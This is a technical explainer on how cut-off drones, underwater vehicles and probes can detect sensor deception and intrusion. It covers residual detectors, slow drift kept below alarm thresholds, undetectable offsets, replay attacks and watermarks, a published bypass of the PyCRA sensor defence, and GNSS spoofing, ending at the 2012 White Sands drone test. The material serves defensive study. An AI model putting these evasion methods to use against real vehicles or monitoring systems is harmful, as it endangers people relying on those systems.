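# How an isolated autonomous system can detect deception and intrusion

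## What an autonomous system loses when it is cut off

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a drone, an underwater vehicle or a space probe, that senses its surroundings and acts on what it senses without step-by-step human instruction. Most of these machines still rely on a human operator, connected by radio, when a reading looks odd or the machine behaves strangely. The operator can compare the reading or behavior with other information and work out whether something has gone wrong. Once the radio link fails, the machine has only its own sensors and computer, and an adversary may have tampered with them.

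In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard asked how operators would know that an autonomous weapon with blocked communications was working correctly and that nobody had compromised it. Vignard left the question open. An equally important question is how much of this the weapon's own computer could establish while the operators were out of reach. Both questions also apply to other autonomous systems, such as a vehicle surveying the seabed.

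### Degrees of isolation

A system is isolated during any period when it can consult neither a human operator nor another platform. Consulting means sending a question and getting the answer while it is still useful, so whether a system is isolated depends partly on how long its decisions can wait.

Voyager 1, a NASA probe launched in 1977, has a working but extremely slow link to Earth. On 18 November 2026 it reached a distance of one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres. A command now takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply takes another 24, so engineers wait about two days to learn whether the command worked (Greenwood, 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*). NASA could not confirm the milestone until the next day, when the probe's reply arrived (Boucher, 2026, *Voyager 1 reaches one light-day from Earth*). Engineers can therefore help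 with a fault that can wait a week, but not with one that needs an answer within the hour.

Underwater links are intermittent as well as slow. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers who modelled how submarine crews might run groups of unmanned vehicles, explain that water quickly weakens light and electronic signals. Without a cable, data travel slowly and not very far, and a distant vehicle sends occasional status updates at most. In their most autonomous arrangement, the vehicles can receive commands but don't need them. The officers assumed that one operator could then look after up to 18 vehicles, compared with three when the vehicles prompt the operator for direction and one when a person supervises continuously. An operator with 18 vehicles is not watching any of them closely, so a vehicle may have almost no supervision even while its link works.

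Transmitting sound also reveals a vehicle's presence, so one that must stay hidden may have a working transmitter but good reason not to use it. It can still receive a message and obey or ignore it, but it cannot check with the sender.

Jamming, which means transmitting radio signals that drown out the ones a receiver needs, puts drones in each of these positions. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones in Ukraine that still fly under manual control, with a neural network steering the last stretch to the target, so their isolation can be brief. Russia's newer drones find their own way, so Ukraine has to jam their satellite navigation instead of an operator link, according to *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026). Such a drone receives satellite signals but has no operator to consult. Jamming those signals too cuts it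 off completely, but it may keep flying. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that some Russian Geran drones can navigate by stored images of the terrain. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* describes two electronic "domes" over Kyiv that block drones dependent on satellite navigation or radio, while autonomous ones still strike the city.

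A machine that loses contact may not be able to tell why. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) points out that missing data are trivial to notice but also easy to blame on a poor network. Long silences are normal for an underwater vehicle, so it can infer very little from another one.

### Deception, intrusion and compromise

Deception is when an adversary manipulates what a system observes but leaves its software and hardware intact. Intrusion is when an adversary makes an unauthorised change to the system's software, hardware, cryptographic keys or trained model. A system is compromised when an adversary is steering its behaviour by either means. A sensor that fails on its own is therefore not a compromise, and neither is a false signal that the system rejects. Dormant malicious code is an intrusion but not yet a compromise,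 because nobody is steering the system.

Other fields define deception and intrusion differently. In the *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, Shirey (2007) defines deception by its result, which is that an authorised party receives false data and believes them. He counts any unauthorised access as intrusion, even by a spy who copies files and alters nothing. Control engineers call every attack on the integrity of data "deception", according to the survey *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016). In the model of Teixeira and colleagues, the adversary adds b to a true reading y, so that the controller receives y + b, and can also corrupt the commands sent to motors and valves. This usage makes sense for a factory, whose data cross a network that outsiders may reach. Aboard a vehicle, the wires between sensor and computer lie inside the hull, so anybody who alters data there has already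 broken in.

The narrower definitions are useful because they separate two problems. A deceived system has bad readings but sound reasoning, so it can at least compare one reading with another. After an intrusion, the adversary may control the program that does the comparing.

*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports the account of a Ukrainian officer whose unit sent Russian drones false commands while posing as their operator. For a time the unit exploited an instruction to reconnect, which made the drone drop its original controller, fail to reconnect and fall to the ground. This was deception, though it looks like a takeover. The drone's software was intact and did what its makers wrote it to do. Shirey distinguishes data integrity, which concerns whether anyone has changed the values, from source integrity, which concerns whether their source deserves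 trust. A forged command can arrive unaltered and still lack source integrity. If the message had made the drone install new software, the unit would have used deception to achieve an intrusion.

Suppose a drone navigates by stored images and its onboard map is false. This is deception before launch if an adversary planted false imagery in a public source and the operators loaded it in good faith, and intrusion if the operators loaded a true map and somebody altered the file afterwards. The drone flies to the same wrong place either way, but comparing the file with the operators' original would expose only the altered map, because the planted map is the operators' original.

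A decoy can cause an error even when the sensor works correctly. The camera records an inflatable tank accurately, but the software labels it a real one. In Shirey's terms, nothing is wrong with the data or their source, but correctness integrity, the relation between values and what they stand for, has failed. This is still deception, because the adversary arranged the scene for the camera to record. If the adversary had instead tampered with the examples used to train the software to recognise tanks, the fault would lie in the trained model and the case would be intrusion.

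The same Ukrainian officer describes another case, which involves no falsehood. When jamming cuts their link, some drones fly on and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Against drones that turn back, the unit jams until the drone turns round, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until it runs out of fuel. The link really does go down and come back, but the unit steers the drone by controlling what it observes and exploiting its rule for coping with isolation. Vignard, quoting the analyst Paul Scharre, lists the exploitation of predictable behaviour among the risks to autonomous weapons, under the name "behavioral hacking".

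### What contact supplies

A system that is cut off loses the second observation of its situation that an operator or a neighbouring platform could provide. It also loses access to an outside verifier, a party that checks which software the machine is running, which a machine has great difficulty checking for itself. It can no longer receive patches for flaws discovered after launch, or an order to return. Vignard asks whether, if a flaw came to light in a weapon on a long deployment with little communication, anyone could patch it remotely, recall it, or at least trigger a safe shutdown.

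Different compromises call for different items on this list.

| What has happened | What the system needs from outside |
|---|---|
| A false signal reaches a sensor | A second observation, from a source that the false signal does not reach |
| A forged command arrives | A second observation of the message: the operator's own record of what went out |
| The operators loaded a false map | A second observation of the terrain, then a corrected map as a patch |
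| A decoy draws the system in | A second observation by another kind of sensor or from another angle, or a recall order from somebody who knows about the decoy |
| An adversary altered the software or the trained model | An outside verifier, then a patch, or a recall order if no patch will do |

Voyager 1 gave an example of the second observation in 2022, with no adversary involved. According to Greenwood, the system that keeps its antenna pointed at Earth began returning data that looked random or did not match what the spacecraft was doing. The probe still carried out commands and sent science data. Those data could hardly have reached Earth from an antenna pointing the wrong way, so the engineers had outside evidence that the pointing was right and the report was wrong. If the probe had been cut off from Earth, it would have had the bad report without this evidence against it.

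Some outside help is less useful than it seems. A second drone of the same make can check what the first one observes, but Vignard notes that one software flaw may be present in every weapon of a class, and two drones with the same flaw can make the same mistake. An attacker can also use the channel that carries help. A vehicle that obeys recall orders will obey a forged one unless it can tell the difference.

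### Detecting, ruling out and surviving

Security here can mean detecting a compromise, ruling one out, or surviving one, and a system can do one without the others. Detecting a compromise means finding evidence that it has happened. Ruling one out requires an argument that covers every attack the adversary could carry out. Surviving one means continuing to behave acceptably during the compromise or recovering afterwards.

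The detector that Teixeira and colleagues analyse shows the gap between the first two. It computes a residual, the difference between what a sensor reports and what the system's own model predicted, and raises an alarm when the residual reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold high enough to allow for noise and model errors, then add a margin to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. Teixeira and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the residual stays below the threshold throughout. An alarm is therefore evidence that something is wrong, though it may be only a fault. The absence of an alarm rules out only attacks that would push the residual to the threshold, and some attacks leave no trace in the residual at any threshold.

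A system can survive the loss of its sensor data without detecting whether the cause is a jammer or bad weather. The same paper cites a theorem about a controller that loses sensor data at random and falls back on the last value it received. If the control loop is stable to begin with, it remains stable at any loss rate below 100%, provided that the machine and its controller would not diverge when left without measurements. Conversely, a drone may detect with certainty that it has lost contact with its operator and still crash. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces security definitions that also separate detection from recovery, which they define as restoring normal operation after a violation.

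### Silence as protection

Isolation can also protect a system. A drone that accepts no commands in flight cannot accept forged ones, so the trick with the reconnect instruction would fail against it. Vignard reports that some people cite the threat of jamming to argue that armed forces need more autonomous weapons for resilience.

However, isolation only protects the system from remote attacks through the command link. An attacker can still reach it through its cameras and satellite receiver. Any changes that somebody made before launch also remain, and operators can no longer send a patch to remove them.

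Vignard argues that a longer deployment, particularly one without communication, also gives an adversary more time to find a system's weaknesses and exploit them unnoticed. She cites the Heartbleed bug, which went undiscovered in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years, and a 2016 estimate that such flaws took ten months on average to be found and patched. Even without access to the vehicle, an adversary can study another copy of the same model while the one at sea keeps running the software it left with. To exploit what it learns, the adversary still needs a way in, through a sensor, a receiver left listening or physical capture, so a long deployment is less risky for a vehicle that offers few of these.

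### What the adversary can do

A claim about detection means little unless it states what the adversary can do. Teixeira and colleagues describe an adversary by its prior knowledge of the system, the data it can read during the attack, and the data or equipment it can disrupt. What the adversary does at each moment depends on what it knew beforehand and what it has read so far. Attacks differ in which of these they need. A replay attack, which records normal sensor readings and plays them back later, requires no model of the system but does require access to its data channels. Another attack in the paper requires perfect knowledge of the machine's dynamics but reads no data during the attack. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021), a study of threats to power systems, uses a similar scheme of knowledge, resources, access and specificity, where specificity means how particular a result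 the attacker wants.

An adversary's capabilities against an isolated vehicle can be divided into what it knows, what it can touch and what it can transmit. Its knowledge includes the vehicle's design, alarm thresholds and rule for a lost link, along with anything it can overhear during the mission. It can touch anything it can physically handle or reprogram in a factory, in a depot or after capture. Vignard raises this concern about commercial components, which may contain deliberate backdoors (hidden behaviour set off by a trigger the adversary knows) as well as accidental flaws. Transmission covers anything the adversary can present to the sensors and receivers during the mission, including decoys in a field as well as radio signals. Physical access mostly leads to intrusion and transmission to deception, though transmission can also lead to intrusion if a receiver accepts new software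 over the air.

The Ukrainian jamming unit knew how the drone would respond and could transmit to it without physical access. A corrupt supplier might tamper with one chip and transmit nothing for years. It is prudent to assume that the adversary knows the system's design, because it can examine machines that crash in its territory. Laichter and Moroziuk include a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier examining the remains of a Geran. The adversary should not have a vehicle's secret keys, provided that each vehicle has its own and the adversary has not had physical access to that vehicle. The adversary can probably transmit to any sensor within range, but seldom to all of them at once with consistent signals. If it could deceive all the sensors in this way and had also tampered with the computer that runs the checks, no onboard test would be useful.

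## When false measurements cannot be told from true ones

Suppose an adversary has falsified some of a vehicle's measurements but has not touched the computer that checks them. The computer can compare each reading with what the vehicle's motion should have produced, and compare the sensors with one another. These checks catch crude attacks easily, but they have limits that better software cannot remove, because some false readings are identical to the true readings from a vehicle in a different place.

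### Checking a reading against a prediction

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues describe the usual check in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*. The computer keeps an estimate of the machine's state, the quantities that determine how it will move next, such as its position and speed. From this estimate and its latest commands to the motors, it predicts the next sensor reading. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading and compares the difference, called the residual, with the alarm threshold. Then it corrects its estimate by a fraction of the residual and repeats the process. Engineers usually set that fraction with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs the uncertainty of the prediction against the noise of the sensor.

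Gusts, vibration and electrical noise mean that the residual is hardly ever zero, even when nothing is wrong. In a healthy machine, though, it has a known spread. The chi-squared test divides each residual by that spread, squares the result and adds up the squares over the last N readings:

g = (z₁/σ)² + (z₂/σ)² + … + (z_N/σ)²

Here z is a residual and σ is its standard deviation in normal operation. With several sensors, a matrix S of variances and covariances replaces σ², and each term becomes zᵀS⁻¹z. In normal operation g follows the chi-squared distribution, so a standard table gives the threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate.

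Suppose a drone is holding an altitude of 100 metres, with a σ of 2 metres and a test that covers ten readings. In healthy cases, g then averages 10 and exceeds the alarm threshold of 18.3 5% of the time. A single reading of 140 metres adds (40/2)² = 400 and sets off the alarm. A reading of 103 metres adds only 2.25, but ten consecutive readings that are each 3 metres above their predictions add 22.5, which also sets it off. An engineer who considers a 5% false alarm rate too high might raise the threshold to 23.2, which a healthy machine exceeds only 1% of the time, but the same ten readings would then pass. The number of false alarms acceptable on one mission therefore limits how small a falsehood the vehicle can detect.

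### Drift below the threshold

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) reports that residual detectors on drones respond well to an abrupt offset but raise no alarm for a long time when a false reading changes slowly. This happens because each time the filter accepts a slightly false reading, its correction step moves the estimate a little towards that reading, and the next prediction starts from the new estimate.

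Suppose the drone's filter corrects its estimate by 0.3 of each residual, and the adversary makes the altimeter show 101 metres whatever the drone does. The computer predicts 100, receives 101 and raises its estimate to 100.3. The autopilot then lowers the drone by 0.3 metres to bring the estimate back to 100, and the cycle repeats. Over ten readings, g is only 10 × (1/2)² = 2.5. After 200 readings, the drone has descended 60 metres.

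These residuals all have the same sign, so a detector that averages them over a longer period would do better. In a healthy drone, the average of 16 residuals should lie within about 1 metre of zero, so an average of 1 metre is already suspicious. By then the drone has lost less than 5 metres. But the adversary can slow the drift to 0.03 metres per reading. The residual then shrinks to 0.1 metres, and the average takes about 1,600 readings to become equally suspicious, by which time the drone has lost 48 metres. A drift ten times slower takes a hundred times as many readings to detect, so a patient adversary gets further before the alarm if the mission lasts long enough.

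The adversary needs to know roughly how the filter and the threshold work. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) describes such an adversary, who manipulates a drone's sensors while keeping the residuals' statistics within the range the detector accepts. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, analysed an attacker who corrupts only some of the sensors and designs the false data to destabilise the machine without triggering the failure detector. Machines that need constant correction to stay upright or on course are especially vulnerable, because a small hidden error grows on its own.

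### Readings that fit a different flight

Drift works because a detector has to tolerate noise. Other attacks would succeed even with perfect sensors and a threshold of zero.

Suppose the drone has an altimeter and a sensor for vertical speed, and an adversary has added 40 metres to every altimeter reading since the computer started. The drone hovers at 100 metres. Its altimeter shows 140 and its speed sensor shows zero, the same readings that a drone hovering at 140 metres would record. If it climbs 5 metres, the readings match those of a drone climbing from 140 to 145.

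Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned this idea into a definition. Write y(x, u, t) for the readings at time t of a machine that started in state x under attack u, where u = 0 means no attack. An attack u is undetectable if there are starting states x₁ and x₂ such that

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

In the example x₁ is a hover at 100 metres, u is the extra 40 metres and x₂ is a hover at 140.

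No algorithm can solve this problem, because a detector is a rule that turns readings into an alarm or no alarm, and the same readings produce the same result. If the rule raises an alarm for the deceived drone at 100 metres, it also raises a false alarm for the drone that is really at 140 metres. A neural network or a faster processor doesn't help, because it has the same readings to work on. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help either, because the probability of an alarm is still the same in both cases.

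Information that excludes the other starting state does help. If the computer has a trustworthy record that the drone took off from the ground a minute ago and climbed 100 metres, it can reject an altitude of 140 metres. For the same reason, the attack fails if the adversary adds the 40 metres all at once in mid-flight. The altimeter then jumps from 100 to 140 metres while the vertical speed stays at zero, which no real flight could produce.

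An altitude of 140 metres with a vertical speed of zero is plausible at any single moment, so only a detector that compares readings over time would catch the jump. Pasqualetti and colleagues call this a dynamic monitor, and they call a detector that considers each moment separately a static monitor. They proved that a static monitor cannot detect any attack that disturbs the machine's motion and leaves its sensors alone. To fool a dynamic monitor, an attacker has to keep the false readings consistent with the laws of motion at every instant.

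A rough idea of the starting state protects the system only temporarily. Weerakkody and colleagues proved that in attacks of this family, the disturbance to the residual fades with time. A chi-squared detector eventually becomes no more likely to raise the alarm than it would be without an attack, so an offset small enough to escape detection at the start will probably remain undetected.

According to Pasqualetti and colleagues, any attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with noise, and an adversary can also hide signals that resemble the noise. They assume an extreme adversary who knows the machine's full model and its exact state at all times and has unlimited computing power. Real adversaries have less knowledge and computing power, but an attack as simple as a constant offset requires little of either.

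### How many sensors are enough

The false altitude goes undetected because only the altimeter measures altitude. The other sensors' readings are the same whether the drone hovers at 100 metres or 140, since its vertical speed is zero at both heights.

Engineers call a machine observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call it s-sparse observable if it stays observable after any s sensors are removed. If there is no noise and up to s sensors may be false, the computer can detect every falsification if and only if the machine is s-sparse observable. The intact sensors then determine the true state by themselves, so any false reading contradicts them. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) relies on this kind of redundancy to rule out undetectable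 attacks.

The computer learns from detection only that something is false. It can recover the true state only if the machine stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. To see why the number doubles, suppose three altimeters read 100, 100 and 140 metres. Each can determine the altitude alone, so the machine remains observable as long as one altimeter is left.

| Altimeters | How many are false | True altitude | Readings | What follows |
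|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One | 100 m | 100, 140 | One reading is false, but it could be either |
| Three | One | 100 m | 100, 100, 140 | If at most one is false, the altitude must be 100 |
| Three | Two, in agreement | 140 m | 100, 100, 140 | Something is false, and a majority vote picks the wrong altitude |
| Three | Three, in agreement | 140 m | 100, 100, 100 | The computer finds nothing wrong |

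If a drone's two altimeters read 100 and 140 metres, its computer cannot tell which reading is false. The drone can fly by the lower reading to avoid hitting the ground, but the adversary then has some control over how high it flies. If a third altimeter also reads 100 and only one of the three is false, the altitude must be 100, because an altitude of 140 would require two false readings. But two false altimeters that agree can outvote the true one. If they disagreed, reading 100 and 120 for example, there would be no majority, and the computer could at least detect that the altitude was uncertain.

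The readings 100, 100 and 140 appear twice in the table, with a different true altitude each time, so the readings alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A vote is trustworthy only if the designers had good reason to believe, before the flight, that an adversary could falsify at most one altimeter. The theorem assumes that limit. Whether one trick could fool all three altimeters depends on how independent they are.

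*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves the general result for a machine whose state x changes according to x(t+1) = Ax(t) and whose sensors report y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t). The matrix A describes the machine's motion, C describes what the sensors measure, and e contains the adversary's additions, which are zero for every intact sensor. The computer can recover the state despite q false sensors if and only if every pair of different starting states would produce different true readings in more than 2q sensors, though not necessarily at the same moment.

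To see why, suppose that states a and b produce different readings on only 2q sensors, and that those sensors are divided into a red half and a blue half. If the true state is a, the adversary makes the red sensors show what b would produce. If the true state is b, the adversary makes the blue sensors show what a would produce. Either way, the red sensors fit b, the blue sensors fit a and the rest fit both, so the computer receives identical readings and cannot tell which state is true. Shoukry and Tabuada expressed the same condition as 2s-sparse observability and proved that it is necessary and sufficient.

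Fawzi and colleagues note that error-correcting codes in telecommunications follow the same arithmetic. If a sender sends each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one. In both fields, correction becomes impossible once half the copies may be false.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost every choice of A and C reaches the best possible limit, which is just under half the sensors. This result is less reassuring for vehicles because "almost every" refers to matrices picked at random, where every part of the state affects every sensor. Real vehicles have sensors with separate jobs, and a drone's altimeter does not measure its heading. If only one of ten sensors measures the quantity that the adversary wants to falsify, the other nine offer little protection.

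If n numbers describe the machine's state, then in the noise-free model, readings after the first n rounds add no information about which sensors are false. The search for the false sensors can also be slow, because the number of possible sets grows quickly. There are 120 ways to choose three false sensors from ten, and about 30 million ways to choose ten from thirty. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster approximate method, which recovers the state under stricter conditions.

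These theorems assume that the set of false sensors stays the same throughout. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey that still gives the 2s rule in this form, explains that taking over a sensor usually takes significant time compared with the estimation, so an attacker is likely to keep the same sensors throughout. That is reasonable if the attacker breaks into sensors one by one, but less convincing if they can turn a transmitter from one sensor to another within seconds.

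Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition of sparse observability to nonlinear machines, which include most aircraft. Sensor noise makes exact recovery impossible, so *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) aims to detect the attacks that noticeably worsen the estimate.

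A system that falls short of the 2q condition can lose its protection suddenly. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the condition to runtime assurance, in which a simple trusted monitor takes over from a complex controller when safety limits are about to be broken. The paper deals with mobile phone networks, but the same logic applies to vehicles. An estimate may get worse gradually as more sensors become false, but the safety guarantee built on it holds up to a certain number of false sensors and then fails completely. In the altimeter example, the error is zero with one false reading and 40 metres with two.

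### Replayed readings and secret signals

Comparing sensors cannot reveal a replay attack on all of them, in which an adversary replays old, healthy readings to hide the damage it is doing. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares this to intruders looping an old security video. Weerakkody and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and relied partly on replay to hide what it was doing.

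Replayed data can pass the residual test because they came from a healthy machine and contain the right amount of noise. When the replay starts, the computer's estimate may not quite match the recording. With many common controllers this mismatch shrinks, and the predictions soon follow the recording. With others it grows and reveals the replay, but a designer can't count on this.

The recording cannot respond to new commands, but this seldom shows when a machine is running steadily, because its commands hardly change. In 2009 Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the commands and checking whether it shows up in the sensor readings. The command becomes u = u\* + Δu, where u\* is what the controller would normally send and Δu is the secret signal, known as a physical watermark. The drone might tilt or climb very slightly at random, for example. Its computer includes these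 movements in its predictions, and in normal flight they appear in the readings. During a replay the readings contain old random movements instead of the current ones, so the residuals spread out and g rises.

Weerakkody and colleagues compare the watermark to a nonce, a random number that one computer sends to another to check that the reply is fresh. They tested it in 1,000 simulated runs of a system with four water tanks, two pumps and two level sensors. A stronger watermark makes a replay easier to detect but disturbs the water levels more. They quantified the disturbance with a standard measure that combines deviations from the target with control effort. In their replay example, the watermark raised this measure by 30%, with the detector set to give false alarms 5% of the time. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, optimised the watermark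 to give the most detection for a fixed loss of performance. For a drone, that loss would mean less accurate flight and higher energy use.

The signal must also remain secret. An adversary who knows both the commands and the machine's dynamics can simulate the right response and send that instead of a recording. Weerakkody and colleagues warn that an insider could work out a poor random number generator from past data and predict every later watermark. A vehicle's random movements are also visible from outside, so an adversary who tracks it accurately enough might be able to add them to the false readings.

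The adversary may not need to know the watermark. If the drone whose altimeter reads 40 metres too high makes a random climb of half a metre, its true altitude goes from 100 to 100.5 metres and the altimeter reading goes from 140 to 140.5. The altimeter shows the expected change because the adversary added an offset to the real reading instead of replacing it. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that this holds for linear machines in general. If an undetectable attack exists, it remains undetectable whatever test signal the defender injects, and the adversary can design it without knowing that signal. They concluded that replay is not the worst case. A watermark therefore works well against an adversary who replaces readings wholesale but does not protect against a well-designed offset.

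Weerakkody and colleagues propose changing the machine itself to counter more knowledgeable attackers. Their "moving target" design attaches an extra device with its own sensors to the machine and uses a secret random sequence to keep changing how the device responds. An attacker may know how the original machine behaves but not how the extra device will behave next. In simulations on the water tanks, an attacker who knew the sequence did a great deal of damage without setting off the alarm, while one who knew only its statistics was easily detected, even with a much smaller attack. The same team's earlier work suggests that a machine that switches randomly between modes can also identify more false sensors than the 2q rule allows for a fixed machine. These defenses require either extra hardware or a vehicle that regularly runs in modes that are not the best for the job.

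*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) tries to make probing practical for drones and robots. The method divides a vehicle's sensors into a secure group and a suspicious group. It uses the secure group to calculate the range of readings each suspicious sensor could give if it had not been attacked, and also calculates the range an attacker could produce without triggering the ordinary alarm. The computer then chooses small extra movements that push these two ranges apart. If they no longer overlap, any false reading that avoids the alarm must fall outside the first range, which reveals the attack. The attacker may know the machine's design and alarm threshold, and may have falsified several sensors at once.

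One study simulated attacks on a drone's satellite navigation and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The simulated attacker can work out the drone's normal commands, but not the extra ones that the defender adds to test the sensors. The method needs some sensors that the attacker definitely cannot reach, and the extra movements must affect every suspicious sensor within a set time. If an attacker only added an offset to the real readings, the false readings would still show the drone's response to the extra commands, and the defender would have to rely on the secure sensors alone.

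Cameras are harder to test, because nobody has an equation for how each pixel should change when a motor turns. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a neural network to predict the change. Their system compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers. The network uses that list and the watermarked command to predict the list for the next image, and repeats this over several steps. A detector adds up the differences between the predicted lists and those computed from the received images, so small but persistent discrepancies accumulate. A replayed recording produces differences both because it contains the old watermark and because it lacks the new one. Another learned component adjusts the watermark's strength according to how suspicious the readings are.

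In one simulation, a robot arm reached for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. If suspicion of the camera persists, a simple backup controller ignores it and brings the robot to a smooth stop. The backup relies on sensors for the robot's own position and speed, which the method assumes the adversary cannot falsify. The method also requires the watermark, a random movement, to have a visible effect. A drone's camera looking down from high above a calm sea might record almost the same image whether or not the drone had made the movement.

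Much of the theory still assumes linear machines, for which a designer can calculate precisely how much a replay will change the spread of the residuals. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) explains that these methods do not transfer easily to nonlinear machines, and proposes choosing the watermark based on limits on how strongly a change in the command can affect the output.

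### Challenging a sensor that emits

A watermark needs controls that the computer can move. The computer can also probe with active sensors, such as radar, lidar and ultrasonic rangefinders, which send out energy and measure what comes back. Passive sensors, such as thermometers and ordinary cameras, only receive energy that is already there.

In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), Shoukry, Martin and colleagues describe PyCRA, a method they first presented in 2015. The sensor stops transmitting for a few milliseconds at random moments. Real objects only reflect the sensor's signal, so the returning signal should then die away. If a signal keeps arriving, somebody else is sending it.

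A clever adversary will switch off as soon as it notices that the sensor has gone silent, but its equipment cannot react instantly. In one example, the sensor goes silent at 5 milliseconds and the adversary's signal takes another 2 milliseconds to disappear. The sensor's own signal fades about 15 times more slowly, which could easily hide the false one. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how its signal should fade, subtracts the prediction and applies a chi-squared test to the residual, which is large during the 2 milliseconds before the adversary's signal disappears.

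The same method can sometimes recover the true measurement. The team tested PyCRA on magnetic sensors of the kind that measure wheel speed in cars, where the true and false signals may have different frequencies. In an illustration with signals at 50 and 120 hertz, only the 50-hertz signal faded as the model predicted when the sensor went silent, so the sensor could discard the 120-hertz signal. The team also proposed weakening the sensor's signal relative to the background noise just before a challenge, so that the adversary takes longer to notice that the signal has stopped.

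PyCRA works only if the adversary has no access to the sensor's hardware or software, the adversary's equipment has an unavoidable delay, and the object being measured is genuine. A decoy that reflects radar like a real vehicle would pass PyCRA's test, because it stops reflecting when the radar stops transmitting.

The assumption about delay turned out to be the weakest. A digital sensor samples at intervals, so an adversary who reacts before the next sample may leave no trace of the delay. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) showed in theory that an attacker could bypass PyCRA completely, then did so in practice on a medical drop counter fitted with the method, using a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. They concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing active sensors existed at the time. Faster sampling makes the attack harder, but an adversary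 can also buy faster equipment.

Shin and colleagues also point out that the adversary receives whatever an active sensor transmits. The adversary can use the transmission to time its false signals and to locate the vehicle. An underwater vehicle that has to stay hidden will therefore use passive sensors instead of sonar pings, and PyCRA cannot challenge passive sensors.

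## False satellite navigation signals

Most drones depend on a satellite navigation receiver for their position. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) include the American GPS, which is the best known, and the European Union's Galileo. Spoofing a receiver means feeding it a false signal that it accepts as real. This can send a vehicle off course, or a weapon out of its permitted area, without any change to the software. Researchers have tested such attacks in the open air with real aircraft and boats. A radar can stop transmitting and listen for an impostor, but a satellite navigation receiver cannot use this method because it is a passive sensor, which only receives signals.

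### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts the time and a description of its own orbit. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, and that error affects every distance equally. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The position has three coordinates, so with b there are four unknowns and the receiver needs four satellites. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) calls this trilateration and notes that most electric air taxis rely heavily on it. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny change in arrival times moves the calculated position a long way.

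A fifth satellite provides a check, because five distances seldom agree on one position by accident. Psiaki and Humphreys, in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, describe this check as a rudimentary defence. It catches a careless forger who sends one or two false signals. A more careful forger calculates the delay each satellite's signal would have at a chosen false position and sends the complete set. The distances then agree perfectly, because they are what a receiver at the false position would measure.

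Anybody can build a receiver for the civil signals because their format is public. This also makes them easy to imitate, since they contain nothing that only a real satellite could produce. They reach the ground with a power of about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, so a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. Military GPS signals use codes that nobody can predict without a secret key. After a free GPS simulator appeared online in 2015, Psiaki and Humphreys wrote that they knew of no civilian receiver on sale that could resist a state-of-the-art attack.

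A receiver can look for physical signs of forgery. The total received power may rise, the false signal may distort the real one, or all the signals may arrive from the same direction. However, a forger who transmits only slightly more power than the satellites may not raise the total enough to be detected, and signals bouncing off buildings cause similar distortions. Measuring direction usually takes several antennas, which add cost and weight.

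### The White Sands test

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas group tried to misdirect a drone in flight at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test. *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), from WNCG, the university's wireless research group, presents it as the first demonstration that a false civil GPS signal could commandeer a civilian drone in mid-flight.

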